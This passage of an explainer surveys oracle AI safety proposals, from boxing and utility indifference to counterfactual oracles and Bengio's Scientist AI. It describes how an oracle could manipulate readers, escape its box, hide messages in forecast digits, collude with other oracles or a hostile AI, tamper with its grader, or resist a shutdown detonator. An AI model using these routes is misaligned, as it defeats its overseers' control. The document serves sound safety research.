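# What Bayesian Scientist AI adds to earlier oracle AI proposals

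## Oracle AI and the boxed design of 2012

An oracle AI is an artificial intelligence that can act on the world only by answering questions. The idea comes from the literature on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in most fields. An oracle would let people use such a system's knowledge without giving it control over machines, money or computer networks. The LessWrong forum's encyclopaedia entry, *Oracle AI*, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who analysed the design at length in 2012 with Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg. In 2017, Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed the counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only when a random event erases its answer before anyone reads it. Since 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues have proposed Scientist AI, a non-agentic AI that explains data and estimates probabilities. According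 to TIME's *A Potential Path to Safer AI Development*, it would put honesty ahead of pleasing people.

Scientist AI also works by answering questions, and critics had already objected that such systems would seek resources to be more accurate, that they would manipulate people through their answers, and that dangerous computation could arise inside them. Whether the newer design avoids these problems depends largely on whether a system can answer hard questions without having goals of its own.

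The case for oracles rests on a comparison with AI that acts. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compares the oracle with the genie, which carries out one high-level command and then waits for the next, and the sovereign, which acts on its own to pursue objectives that may be far in the future. Katja Grace's reading guide, *Superintelligence 15*, follows the comparison page by page. A genie looks more dangerous than an oracle, because anyone who wants to confine a genie tightly would do better to deny it access to the world and ask it for blueprints instead of actions. An oracle's plan always has to go through a person before it is carried out. Narrow oracles with superhuman ability, such as the pocket calculator Bostrom gives as an example, already exist and harm nobody.

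The advantage is smaller than it first appears. Bostrom points out that each kind of system can more or less imitate the others, so an oracle whose instructions people carry out faithfully acts as a genie. An oracle that works exactly as its builders intended can also serve a bad purpose if the wrong person asks the questions. Grace adds that people have to be present to ask, read and decide, which could make oracles too slow to compete with systems that run unattended. For these reasons Bostrom declines to rank the designs in a simple order of safety, although he allows that an oracle whose goals differ from those of its users might still be useful to them.

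He also leaves open whether an oracle is a tool with no goals or a rational agent with only one output channel.

### Agents, goals and probabilities

In this literature, an agent is a system that chooses its actions by their expected results. Its goal is the standard it uses to rank those results. Theorists usually write the goal as a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number. Neither term implies feelings. A chess program that searches for winning moves has the goal of winning in this sense.

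Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, distinguishes final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues as a means to something else. He defends two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, so a superintelligence could have the sole aim of calculating decimal places of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a very wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The instrumental subgoals Bostrom discusses are self-preservation, keeping one's present goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and the acquisition of resources. He credits Stephen Omohundro with the pioneering papers on the subject but avoids Omohundro's word "drives"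 because an aim can be convergent without being a drive. Filing a tax return, for example, is a fairly convergent aim among modern people.

Giving the agent a modest task does not remove the incentive. Bostrom imagines an agent whose final goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to verify their number and specifications, and then to verify those checks. Each round of tests is worth less than the last, but the agent has reason to continue as long as no other action has a higher expected utility. The same reasoning applies to an oracle whose goal is to give a correct answer. In a similar but older thought experiment, perhaps originating with Marvin Minsky, an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis converts the solar system into computing hardware to do so.

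Bostrom qualifies the thesis. Acquiring knowledge and computing power takes resources, and an agent with access to reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own. An agent that cannot easily turn raw matter into useful equipment may not find expansion worthwhile. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow later used decision theory to examine the thesis. Gallow reports that agents with randomly selected desires still show certain biases, including towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving their own desires. This supports part of Bostrom's list, but it does not by itself establish that an oracle would seek resources, which depends on its goal and options.

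Scientist AI adds the vocabulary of probability. A prior is the probability that a reasoner gives a hypothesis before seeing the data, and a posterior is the probability it gives afterwards. Bayes' rule calculates the posterior by multiplying the hypothesis's prior by the probability of the data if that hypothesis is true, then dividing by the sum of these products over all the hypotheses. Suppose a pump has stopped, and past experience gives a 20% chance of a worn seal and an 80% chance of a blocked filter. An engineer then finds a puddle underneath. Worn seals leave a puddle in 90% of cases and blocked filters in 15%. The product is 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18 for the seal and 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.12 for the filter. Dividing each by their sum, 0.30, gives a posterior of 60% for the seal and 40% for the filter.

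This arithmetic does not favour one state of the pump over another. But an agent whose goal is to diagnose the fault correctly has a reason to look for the puddle. If it does not look, its best guess is the filter, which is right 80% of the time. If it looks, it can name the seal when there is a puddle and the filter when there is none, and be right 86% of the time. Bostrom cites the general result that, in standard formal models, the value of information is never negative and is zero only when the information could not change any decision. These models assume, among other things, that knowledge has no value for its own sake. Computing a posterior is thus a separate activity from seeking the means to a better one, and much of the dispute over oracles concerns whether a very capable system could do the first without the second.

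In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that even an oracle meant to "just answer questions" would need goals to decide how to think. It would have to plan what knowledge to acquire, distil its sensor data, pick one answer out of a vast number of possible ones, and improve its own code until it was intelligent enough to do all this well. He thinks people overlook this work because they don't notice themselves doing it. Someone who glances at a watch and replies "7:30" does not think about having bought the watch, or having learned in infancy how to turn their head. Yudkowsky concedes that one may quibble over the word "goal", but insists that the oracle must contain a powerful optimization process, whatever it is called.

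The argument is stronger against some oracles than others. If designers supply all the data and fix the code in advance, the oracle no longer plans inquiries or improves itself, which removes the most obvious way for instrumental subgoals to arise. It still has to distill the data and select an answer. Yudkowsky argues that confining a powerful optimizer to answering questions as its programmers intended is itself a large technical problem rather than a way to avoid one, but he does not claim that an oracle is impossible.

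### Boxing and the other precautions

In *Thinking inside the box*, published in *Minds and Machines*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) take up that technical problem and examine how people might control an oracle that has goals. They picture software running on a computer in one definite place, with one specified channel for questions and another for answers. The designers control whatever else the oracle receives, preferably as read-only data without an internet connection, and the operators may return the system to an earlier state after an answer. The three authors assume that the oracle pursues something rather than passively answering questions. They use the language of motives to describe patterns in its behaviour, without supposing that those patterns resemble human ones.

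The rest of the paper builds on this assumption. The precautions fall into two broad groups, those that limit what the oracle can do and those that change what it has reason to do.

Boxing is one of the methods that limit an AI's abilities. It restricts the AI's channels to the outside world, and its appeal is that designers don't need to know the AI's motives. They do need to have found every channel, and the channel they permit must be harmless. The second requirement is harder to meet, because an oracle whose answers changed nothing in the world would be useless. Yudkowsky had made the same complaint in 2008, writing that "human beings are not secure systems". Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom recommend physical limits for every oracle but do not think such limits are sufficient on their own.

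Resets are meant to make it harder for the oracle to manipulate its operators. If the operators restore the oracle to its earlier state after each answer, it loses what it learned about the question and the person who asked it. It therefore cannot build trust over several conversations, study an operator's habits or adjust to how its last answer was received. This precaution assumes that serious manipulation takes more than one exchange. Resets do not remove any motive to manipulate, and an oracle with goals that extend past the reset could still choose a single answer for its distant effects. The operators also give up the follow-up questions that make an expert adviser valuable.

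The most ordinary of the measures is to restrict the questions, which assumes that people can recognise a dangerous question before they hear the answer. Some questions are obviously dangerous, such as a request for a weapon design, but others require more than they appear to. Yudkowsky gives the example "What is the code of an AI that always does the right thing?", which an oracle could answer properly only if it already contained a complete account of what the right thing is. Questions that ask for a long plan or an unfamiliar machine raise a related difficulty, because the people who asked may be unable to check the answer. *Thinking inside the box* therefore also considers how to measure an oracle's accuracy. A good record on checkable questions is some evidence about the others, but only if the oracle handles both kinds in the same way, which an agent with its own goals may not do.

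The remaining precautions change the oracle's motives. An ideal oracle would try to give the most accurate answer it could in reasonable time, and would decline questions that its makers consider dangerous. This is hard to express as a utility function. If only accuracy counts, the oracle has a reason to seek control over its surroundings, because control would make its answers more accurate. Rewarding speed and low resource use as well creates other distortions. In Yudkowsky's example, the universe is filled with tiny users who ask tiny questions and receive quick answers that use few resources. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom consider limits of time and space as a remedy. The utility function might count only answers that arrive before a certain date, or might stop rising if the oracle extends itself beyond its box. Both rules need exact definitions of time and location, which the three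 researchers think would be more tractable than defining human values, though nobody has completed them.

A cruder rule would forbid every effect on the world except the answers. Yudkowsky shows that this fails because even a spinning hard drive exerts a minute gravitational pull on its surroundings, so the oracle would break the rule just by thinking. If the penalty for any breach is infinite, every available action carries the same infinite penalty, and the utility function gives the oracle no basis for choosing among them.

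Unlike boxing, these methods assume that designers can install a chosen goal and that the goal will stay in place while the system learns or rewrites itself.

### Utility indifference

Utility indifference, one method in the group, has an exact mathematical form. It removes an agent's reason to care whether a particular event happens and leaves its other preferences alone. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) begins with an AI whose makers do not fully understand its motives, and a guard who holds a detonator in case the AI turns against them. A capable AI would have reason to interfere with the detonator before doing anything else. But if it valued its own destruction exactly as highly as a successful defection, interfering would bring no benefit and might go wrong, so the AI would leave the detonator alone.

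Setting those two values equal by hand would require the makers to know what the AI counts as a successful defection, and if they knew that, they could simply forbid it. Armstrong's construction does without this knowledge. Let *u* be the agent's utility function, and let *X* be a chance event, such as a quantum measurement, with the outcomes 0 and 1. Group together all the possible worlds that have the same history up to *X*. Within one such group, call the worlds with outcome 0 *E*₀ and those with outcome 1 *E*₁, and write *U*(*E*₀) and *U*(*E*₁) for the average utility of each set, weighted by probability. The new utility function, *v*, agrees with *u* on every world in *E*₀ and on every world where *X* never takes place. For a world *w* in *E*₁ it is

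*v*(*w*) = *u*(*w*) − *U*(*E*₁) + *U*(*E*₀).

The average of *u*(*w*) over *E*₁ is *U*(*E*₁), so it cancels the second term and leaves *U*(*E*₀). Both outcomes then have the same expected utility, whatever the history before them. Armstrong proves from this that an agent maximizing *v* makes the same decisions before *X* no matter how probable each outcome is.

Suppose outcome 1, which has a probability of 99%, sets off the explosives, and a defecting agent obtains a utility of 100 if they stay silent and 0 if they explode. Under *u*, defecting at once has an expected utility of 1. Disabling the explosives first, a plan that works half the time and yields nothing otherwise, has an expected utility of 50, so the agent disables them. Under *v*, the correction adds 100 to the worlds with an explosion, so defecting at once is worth 100 while the longer plan is still worth 50. The agent therefore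 defects at once, and the explosives go off with a probability of 99%. Indifference preserves the safeguard but does not make this agent any less inclined to defect.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that an oracle could answer as though nobody would ever see its output. It would then have nothing to gain from wording the answer to influence a reader. Armstrong had outlined a mechanism for this in an earlier forum post, *AI indifference through utility manipulation*. Each answer would pass through a quantum process with a tiny chance of erasing it before anyone saw it, and this chance would be used to make the oracle indifferent to the consequences of its answers. The counterfactual oracle grew out of this idea.

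In the same post, Armstrong compares the method with an alternative that alters the AI's probabilities instead of its utilities, so that the AI treats one outcome as impossible. He thought this unwise because the AI would hold a false belief and might work out that people had planted it, and why. It would also still prefer one outcome to the other, so it might act to change its own prior. With utility indifference, the oracle's beliefs stay accurate, which matters because an oracle's purpose is to tell people what is true.

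The correction requires the oracle to maximize a utility function that its designers can inspect and edit, which is a strong assumption. Today's language models contain no explicit function of that kind, so it is unclear where the correction would be applied. Armstrong names other difficulties that would arise even in a suitable system. People are unlikely to be able to sort all possible worlds by their history, and leaving the sorting to the AI is potentially dangerous. His partial answer is that a coarse sorting already gives the right averages and stays valid when refined, and that people can check that the two averages match at whatever level of detail they understand. The outcome of the event must also remain uncertain until it occurs. If the AI discovers beforehand that outcome 0 cannot happen, the formula requires dividing zero by zero, so Armstrong prefers a quantum measurement to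 an ordinary coin toss.

Self-improvement worries Armstrong more. An AI that redesigns itself may also replace its utility function. He expects an indifferent agent to choose another indifferent function, since it would normally see no disadvantage, but he is not certain. For instance, the AI might raise the value of defecting in worlds where the chance event never happens. The formula would still hold in that case, but the guard would gain nothing from it.

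After reviewing each method, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that oracles might be safer than unrestricted AI but remain potentially dangerous. Physical controls are necessary but not enough, and the other methods, as of 2012, were incomplete or brought dangers of their own. The comparison still favours oracles because any method that can make a free agent safer can also be used on an oracle, while boxing and resets are of little use with a system that has to act in the open. *Oracle AI* notes that even this cautious conclusion has been disputed. Critics who think that every oracle is an agent see little gain in limiting its outlets, because the hard problem of giving a powerful agent the right goals remains.

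### The three objections

An oracle whose goal is accuracy would have reason to acquire computing power, data and control over its surroundings, since each could improve its answers. Yudkowsky made the core of this argument in 2008, and the 2012 paper includes it in a discussion of an oracle that values only accuracy. *Superintelligence* covers it in chapter 8 under "infrastructure profusion", which the encyclopaedia entry *Malignant AI failure mode* defines as turning large parts of the accessible universe into infrastructure for some goal, at the expense of humanity's long-term potential.

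**Manipulating the reader.** An oracle might choose an answer for its effect on the reader rather than its truth. The 2012 paper discusses this as social engineering, the exploitation of human psychological weaknesses, and *Superintelligence* considers how to constrain an oracle (pp. 146–147). In *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, an Oxford Martin School interview about the book, Bostrom made the general point that a superintelligence that cannot affect the physical world directly may be able to get people to act for it.

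The process that produces an answer could itself be harmful, either because it contains a search that behaves like an agent or because it simulates minds whose treatment matters morally. Bostrom calls the harm to simulated minds "mind crime" and discusses it in chapter 8 of *Superintelligence*. He raises the worry about search in chapter 10, in the passage on tool AIs. *Superintelligence 16 tool AIs* reconstructs his argument there as the claim that a strong enough search process is more or less a goal. The version of the worry about search that bears most directly on Scientist AI came in the late 2010s, when other researchers asked whether machine learning might produce an inner optimizer, a goal-directed process that arises inside a model during training without anyone having specified it.

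## Counterfactual and low-bandwidth oracles

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) try to remove the objection that an oracle could manipulate people (later citations spell the second name O'Rorke). They assume that boxing works perfectly, but otherwise they make the oracle as dangerous as possible. It is arbitrarily intelligent, it gets the highest possible reward for escaping, and at least one of its possible answers would lead someone to release it.

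They model this as a Markov decision process, in which an agent chooses an action, moves to another state and collects a reward. The oracle can give one of many ordinary outputs, which end the episode, or the output *e*, which leads to escape. A capable oracle with no further restrictions gives *e*. They justify this pessimism by arguing that nobody knows how powerful future systems will be or how easily an answer can manipulate people, and that a method which works in the hardest case should also work in easier ones. They propose two methods, a counterfactual oracle that earns nothing by giving *e* and a low-bandwidth oracle that cannot give it.

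### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

If people always switched the oracle off and threw its answer away, it would gain nothing by manipulating them or by being right. The counterfactual oracle keeps the reward for being right. After the oracle answers, a random event outside its control determines what happens. Usually, people read the answer, but only after the oracle has shut down with a reward of zero. Occasionally, the erasure event occurs instead, so the answer stays hidden and an automated system waits for the true result and scores the answer against it.

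Let *F* be the quantity in question, such as a company's profit next year, and let *o* be the oracle's output. Write *E* for the erasure event and *I*ᴇ for its indicator, which is 1 if the erasure occurs and 0 if it does not. The reward is

*R* = *I*ᴇ × *S*(*F*, *o*).

Here *S* is a proper scoring rule, meaning a score whose expected value is highest when the output equals the expected value of *F*. Any strictly convex, differentiable function *g* gives one through the formula *S*(*F*, *o*) = *g*(*o*) + (*F* − *o*)*g*′(*o*). Taking *g*(*o*) = *o*² gives *S* = 2*Fo* − *o*², which is the squared-error penalty, −(*F* − *o*)², plus *F*². Armstrong had used this rule in his workshop slides *AI safety* for what he called a scoring oracle.

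The expected reward has one part for the case with an erasure and one for the case without. Let ε be the probability of erasure. Without an erasure the indicator is 0, so that part is (1 − ε) × 0, whatever the answer does to its readers. With an erasure nobody reads *o*, so *o* cannot affect *F*, and the expected value of *F* is some fixed number *m*. Under the squared rule, the whole expected reward is then

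ε(2*mo* − *o*²) = ε(*m*² − (*m* − *o*)²).

This is highest when *o* = *m*. The factor ε makes every reward smaller but does not change which answer is best. For example, if *m* is 6, answering 6 is worth 36ε and answering 7 is worth 35ε. The oracle therefore reports what it expects to happen if nobody reads its report.

Suppose the probability of erasure is 0.01. An honest answer scores 0.9 whether or not anyone reads it. A manipulative answer scores 0.5 if it stays hidden, but 1.0 if people read it, because they then act in a way that makes it look right.

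| When the score counts | Honest answer | Manipulative answer |
|---|---|---|
| In every case | 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.900 | 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 1.0 = 0.995 |
| Only after an erasure | 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 | 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 |

The erasure rule reverses the order, even though people still read 99% of the answers.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) presents the same reasoning as a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. In an ordinary question-answering system, a path leads from the answer through the state of the world to the reward, so the system can gain by changing the world. If people read a counterfactual oracle's answer, its reward is always zero, which removes the arrows into the reward. If they don't read it, there is no arrow from the answer to the world, so the oracle never has both the incentive and the ability to influence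 the world at the same time.

The formula does not answer the objection about resources. In this model, only the perfect box keeps the oracle from acquiring more data and computing power.

### Exact questions and real erasures

The scoring system must be able to judge an answer that nobody has used, which limits the oracle to quantities that people can define exactly in advance and the scoring system can observe later. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if, after the answer is erased, doctors still test the treatment and the result reaches the scoring system. Armstrong and O'Rourke stress that the quality of the answers people read depends on how well the system scores unread answers.

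Within that restriction, the format is fairly flexible. Users can tie many questions to one erasure event and add up the scores. They can also ask for the most likely value of a variable together with its probability. Armstrong's slides include a conditional version, which rewards the oracle only if both the erasure and some further event *X* occur. The oracle's best answer is then its expectation given both events.

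Erasures must actually happen, and each one deprives the users of an answer they wanted. They also cannot safely ask a second oracle instead, because the first might foresee this, and its best answer would then describe a world in which people had read the second oracle's forecast. A reader of *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's announcement of the work, asked why the oracle should not assume that all its future answers would also go unread, which would make it safe to ask again. Armstrong replied that its answers would then describe a world where someone had asked *n* times and lost every answer. Such a world has a probability of εⁿ, or one in a million for three questions at ε = 0.01, and the person asking would probably be behaving strangely by then. He preferred to make erasures rarer.

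Rare erasures are a problem if the oracle has to learn from its scores. At an erasure rate of 1%, collecting 500 scored answers takes about 50,000 questions. A learner could also treat the automatic zeros as evidence that its answers were bad, so it is better to leave those episodes out of training.

Armstrong and O'Rourke did so in their one experiment. They trained a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, company number *i* made a profit of 26 − *i*. If people saw it, the profit was 70% of that figure plus 60% of the forecast, so publishing a forecast of 25 for the most profitable company, which would otherwise have earned 25, raised its profit to 32.5. The network's error fell to zero on erased forecasts but not on published ones, because it was predicting profits in a world without publication.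 The experiment shows clearly what the oracle predicts, but it does not test safety against a scheming oracle, since this network had no way to scheme.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that a counterfactual oracle forecasts what happens if nobody reads its reply. Anyone who reads the reply is not in that world, so the forecast is about the wrong world whenever the outcome depends on what that person believes.

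Real erasures deprive users of some answers, so some later designs do without them. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) confines erasures to the planning world, a model that the system uses to choose its answer. Users lose no answers, but there are also no scored examples of what happens when an answer goes unread, so accuracy depends on how well the model represents that case. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the paper that sets out Scientist AI, puts the condition in the question instead. Users may ask how likely an event is assuming that the AI's output has no influence, for instance because someone deletes it at once. If that assumption contradicts the training data, the conditional probability is undefined and any number might look valid. An oracle with real erasures avoids this problem because the event it conditions on happens at a known rate.

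### A short list of answers

The low-bandwidth oracle is rewarded for answers that people read, so it still has a reason to manipulate them. To protect against this, its designers restrict it to a list *L* of answers that, as far as they can tell, could not lead to an escape. In the strictest version, the list contains only "yes" and "no". For more general answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones, but they give no method for making the estimate.

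One bit can distinguish 2 answers, five bits 32, and ten bits 1,024. People can read 32 answers beforehand and consider how they would respond to each, but they cannot do this for every possible page of text, and a page is long enough to contain a persuasive argument or computer code.

Suppose the list contains companies and the question is whose shares will do best over the next week. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose the reward

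*R*(*o*) = (|*L*| − *r*(*o*)) / (|*L*| − 1),

where |*L*| is the number of companies and *r*(*o*) is the rank of the chosen one at the end of the week. The best performer earns the oracle 1 and the worst earns it 0. But people will trade on the answer, and if naming a company is enough to send its shares to the top, the oracle is deciding the result. Good questions for this design are "top answer preserving", which means that the answer with the highest expected reward is the same as it would be if the oracle had stayed silent. The worst are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

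In return, people can judge an answer after acting on it, so they can ask vaguer questions than they could ask the counterfactual oracle. To find the most promising research project on a list, they can fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The judgement can be entirely subjective, and nobody has to explain the standard to the oracle if it is intelligent enough to work out what the judges will like.

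The reward must also be episodic, meaning that it depends on one answer and is settled before the next question. An oracle that added up rewards over many questions could spread a dangerous message across a series of harmless answers. Several oracles working together could do the same. If people trust messages of at most five bits and a question has 1,024 possible answers, they might ask one oracle for the first five bits of the answer and another for the last five. This is safe if people can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. If they can check only the complete answer, each oracle can supply half of a message that gets both released.

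### Finding uses for them

In a 2019 forum post called *Contest*, Armstrong offered $1,000 for safe and useful questions to ask the oracles. He set aside $350 for the best question for each design and $300 for interesting ideas that did not quite work. He acknowledges that making the oracles safe also makes them less useful. People cannot discuss a question with either oracle to clarify its terms, and a counterfactual oracle's answer is about "another world, that we don't inhabit".

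Armstrong's own example was choosing among a million AI safety projects. A counterfactual oracle can help if the funders commit to a plan for when its answer is erased. In that case, they would pick two teams at random, fund both for a year and compare the results. The funders ask the oracle which team would most consistently beat the others in such a comparison.

*Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* gives the prize for the counterfactual oracle to Wei Dai, a contributor to the AI Alignment Forum. One of Wei Dai's entries asks for the best posts that will appear on that forum over a future period if nobody sees the prediction. After an erasure, a program measures how closely the predicted posts resemble the ones readers rated highest. In the other strong entries, the oracle likewise tells people what they would have achieved by doing the work themselves. Wei Dai shared the low-bandwidth prize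 with William_S, whose oracle picks the most promising line of criticism of a plan for building a safe AI. People spend equal time on that line and on a random one, then judge which was more useful.

The entries also exposed limits. Wei Dai pointed out that an oracle asked to predict future newspapers would miss any disaster severe enough to disable its scoring system, and might give its users a false sense of security. In another entry, Wei Dai has the oracle predict what a committee would recommend. Someone then carries out the recommendation, which may be to ask the oracle another question. Repeating this often enough turns the oracle into an agent, even though each answer is an honest forecast.

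An oracle that can only pick from a short list of answers can still make a choice that matters a great deal. Wei Dai suggested letting a low-bandwidth oracle pick the action with the best consequences from a human-written list. A commenter replied that if a hostile AI were about to arise and one of the listed actions would stop it, the oracle would recommend a different action, because the hostile AI could later give the oracle the maximum reward.

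### Erasure as a choice of training data

Like utility indifference, the 2017 design assumes that designers can set the oracle's goal directly. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, translates the design into machine learning terms. An erasure means that the current question is randomly selected as a training example. The training is supervised, meaning an algorithm adjusts the system to bring its output closer to a correct answer, called the label. The output stays in protected storage until the label exists, so it cannot influence the label. Training continues as long as people use the system, which lets it adapt as the world changes.

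The random choice of training examples comes from *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, a post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. If the system cannot predict which questions will become training examples, it cannot treat them differently from the rest, so a system that behaves well on the examples should behave well on every question. Christiano expects this to be overkill in most applications and thinks it is useful mainly as evidence that a robust method exists with tolerable overhead. The guarantee covers the system's behaviour only until it answers, and not what readers do with the answer, because nobody reads its answers to the training questions.

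Alex Turner objected, in a reply to Wei Dai, that the grader is a physical machine in the same world as the oracle. He argued that if safety depends on a grader that is very hard to hack, the proposal has the same problems as boxing. Wei Dai thought that a stored output and a simple distance measure would leave much less to attack than ordinary reinforcement learning does. Christiano answered that gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, does not favour models that tamper with the grader, so the danger is goals that a model might pick up by accident.

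Wei Dai then raised a problem with this answer. A model might be trying to minimize either the real distance between its output and the label or the number that the grader reports. Both goals produce the same behavior as long as the model doesn't tamper with anything, so the training examples can't be used to distinguish them. Even a model that tries to minimize the real distance could do so by changing the label, if it escaped its box. A safe model would have to reduce its error while ignoring any influence it had over the label, and Wei Dai called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

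*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes a test for whether a model chooses forecasts that are easy to make come true. Researchers ask the model which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. They ask once after telling it that they will try to do whatever it predicts, and again after telling it that they will ignore its answer. If the model favours simple experiments only in the first case, it may be choosing forecasts that are easy to fulfil. A model that recognised the test could behave well in both cases.

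The restriction to a single episode raises a similar problem. A reader of *Oracle paper* imagined a counterfactual oracle that answers every question with the same escape message. Eventually people would read it, release the oracle and let it collect the maximum reward. In the worked example above, the manipulative answer would beat the honest one if this happened in slightly more than 0.4% of the cases where people read it. Armstrong replied that the episode ends before anyone reads the answer, and that designers can build the utility function so that nothing later counts. That is a good reply for an agent whose utility function people can write, but for a trained model it is a prediction about what training produces, and opinions differed. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, thought that a model could easily come to care about later episodes even if training never rewarded this,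 because such models may be simpler. Wei Dai expected gradient descent to correct the tendency, because giving up accuracy for a later advantage lowers the model's current score.

### What else is true when the answer is erased

A counterfactual oracle is rewarded only in worlds where the erasure occurs, and something in those worlds may corrupt its answers. Wei Dai gives the example of an oracle that predicts a hostile agent, such as an unfriendly government or another AI, will take control of its reward. The oracle's best answer is then whichever one that agent will reward. Since the oracle answers before anyone knows whether the erasure will occur, its users will usually read an answer chosen to please the agent.

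A contestant called cousin_it won $150 for a more elaborate version, the "bucket chain". Suppose an oracle forecasts some quantity two days ahead, and a hostile AI will seize power in one day. If the forecast was erased before anyone read it, the AI can still set the quantity to match it or reward the oracle directly. The AI does so only if the forecast contains a message, perhaps hidden in the last decimal places, that would cause readers to build such an AI sooner. When the forecast isn't erased, people read the message and the hostile AI arrives earlier. If another oracle's forecast period covers that earlier date, the AI can make the same deal with that oracle, and so the danger can move further back in time from one oracle to the next.

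The oracle needs only ordinary reasoning about its own reward to take part in the bargain. The hostile AI is less certain to take part because, as another participant in *Contest* observed, it must be willing to accept a loss in its own world to take over a world in which the erasure never happened. At first cousin_it concluded that oracles with long answers should not be used. The same participant thought this too categorical, since such oracles might still be the best option available. Participants then arrived at a partial remedy. After an erasure, people stop using *N*-day oracles for *N* days and compensate the clients from a kind of insurance, which is affordable because erasures are rare. This breaks the chain between oracles, but a hostile AI that arises within a single forecast period can still make the bargain once. Shorter forecast periods give it less time to do so.

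Two counterfactual oracles may also be able to help each other, even if no hostile AI is on the way. If their erasure events are independent, people will sometimes read one oracle's answer while the other's is hidden and waiting to be scored. Each oracle could include in its answer a design for an AI that would reward the other. An oracle isn't rewarded when people read its own answer, but it can benefit when they read its partner's, so it has a reason to include the design if it expects its partner to reason the same way. Using the same erasure event for all oracles would remove this opportunity, but each oracle would have to be sure that no others existed outside the arrangement.

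## How Scientist AI is meant to work

A counterfactual oracle still pursues a reward, so it might make a deal with a hostile AI or with another oracle. Yoshua Bengio's group wants to build a system that has no goals and no preference about what happens after it answers. In February 2025 the group published a research plan without equations, and in mid-2026 it published a mathematical account of the component that makes the predictions.

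### A world model and an inference machine

The 2025 plan, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divides Scientist AI into two parts. A world model generates causal theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. Each query describes some circumstances and a possible answer, and the machine returns the probability that the answer is true in those circumstances. For the stopped pump described earlier, the circumstances might be "there is a puddle under the pump" and the answer "the seal is worn".

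The world model keeps many theories and weights each one by Bayes' rule. Every extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its prior, so a theory 10 bits longer than its rival starts with 1/1,024 of the rival's weight and can overtake it only by explaining the data better. The inference machine then takes a weighted average of the theories' predictions. Suppose two theories have equal weight, and one gives an experiment a 2% chance of causing an explosion while the other gives it 40%. The average is 21%. Ordinary training might settle on the first theory alone, since it fits the data as well as the second, and the system would then report 2%. Bengio's group considers this protection against overconfidence an important safety advantage of Bayesian methods.

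The group separates the world model from the inference machine because describing how something works often takes much less information than answering questions about it. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large neural network. AlphaGo surpassed human players by training on games generated from the rules, and a world model could likewise generate artificial cases for training the inference machine. More computing power would then improve the answers even without more data. Go is an easier case, though, because programmers know its rules exactly. Scientist AI has to learn its world model, and any mistake in the model would carry over into the artificial cases. The group acknowledges that this approach has generally done less well when a system has to learn the model.

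Calculating exact probabilities is infeasible. To find the probability that it rained, given that the grass is wet, the machine would have to consider every other explanation, such as a sprinkler or melted snow, and every relevant fact that the question leaves out. A hundred unstated yes-or-no facts allow about 10³⁰ combinations. Scientist AI would therefore use a neural network trained to approximate the result. One candidate method is the generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which learns to produce objects with frequencies proportional to a score. If the score is a theory's prior probability multiplied by the probability it gives to the data, a perfectly trained network produces each theory with a frequency equal to its posterior probability. This avoids calculating the sum over all theories in the denominator of Bayes' rule.

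A real network may still miss good theories. Bengio's group compares its search to that of a visually impaired person looking for all the world's mountains with an altimeter, which gives the height only of the places they visit. Supplying theories that human scientists have already proposed would help, but it could not rule out the existence of better ones. Limited computing power also affects which theories the network relies on. Quantum physics covers molecules in principle, but solving its equations for large molecules takes too much computation, so an approximate system would give more weight to the cruder theories of chemistry.

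### Which parts of agency the design restricts

The group describes three "pillars" of agency to explain how this system differs from an agent. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Affordances are the actions open to a system. *The Scientist AI*, an overview for non-specialists by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, contrasts a scale, which can only display weights, with a language model that can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the tendency to favour one outcome over another when everything else is equal. A classifier trained only to match its probabilities to the data has no such preference, but would acquire one if its designers arbitrarily gave one category twice the weight of another.

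Scientist AI is meant to keep intelligence but restrict the other two pillars of agency, the ability to act and the pursuit of goals. Its only action is to output a probability, which should be the best available estimate, so the system has nothing to choose. Its training should give it no reason to favour any outcome. It would also keep no memory between queries, because an agent that pursues a goal over time needs some way to keep track of it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that removing any one pillar would prevent most of the ways people could lose control of an AI, but the group restricts two for redundancy. Fornasiere and colleagues claim only that removing one would substantially reduce the risks.

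The restriction on affordances is the weaker of the two, because people will act on the probabilities, and a system that only approximates the best estimate could output any of many slightly different numbers. The case for safety therefore depends mostly on the system having no goals.

### The target and the meaning of honesty

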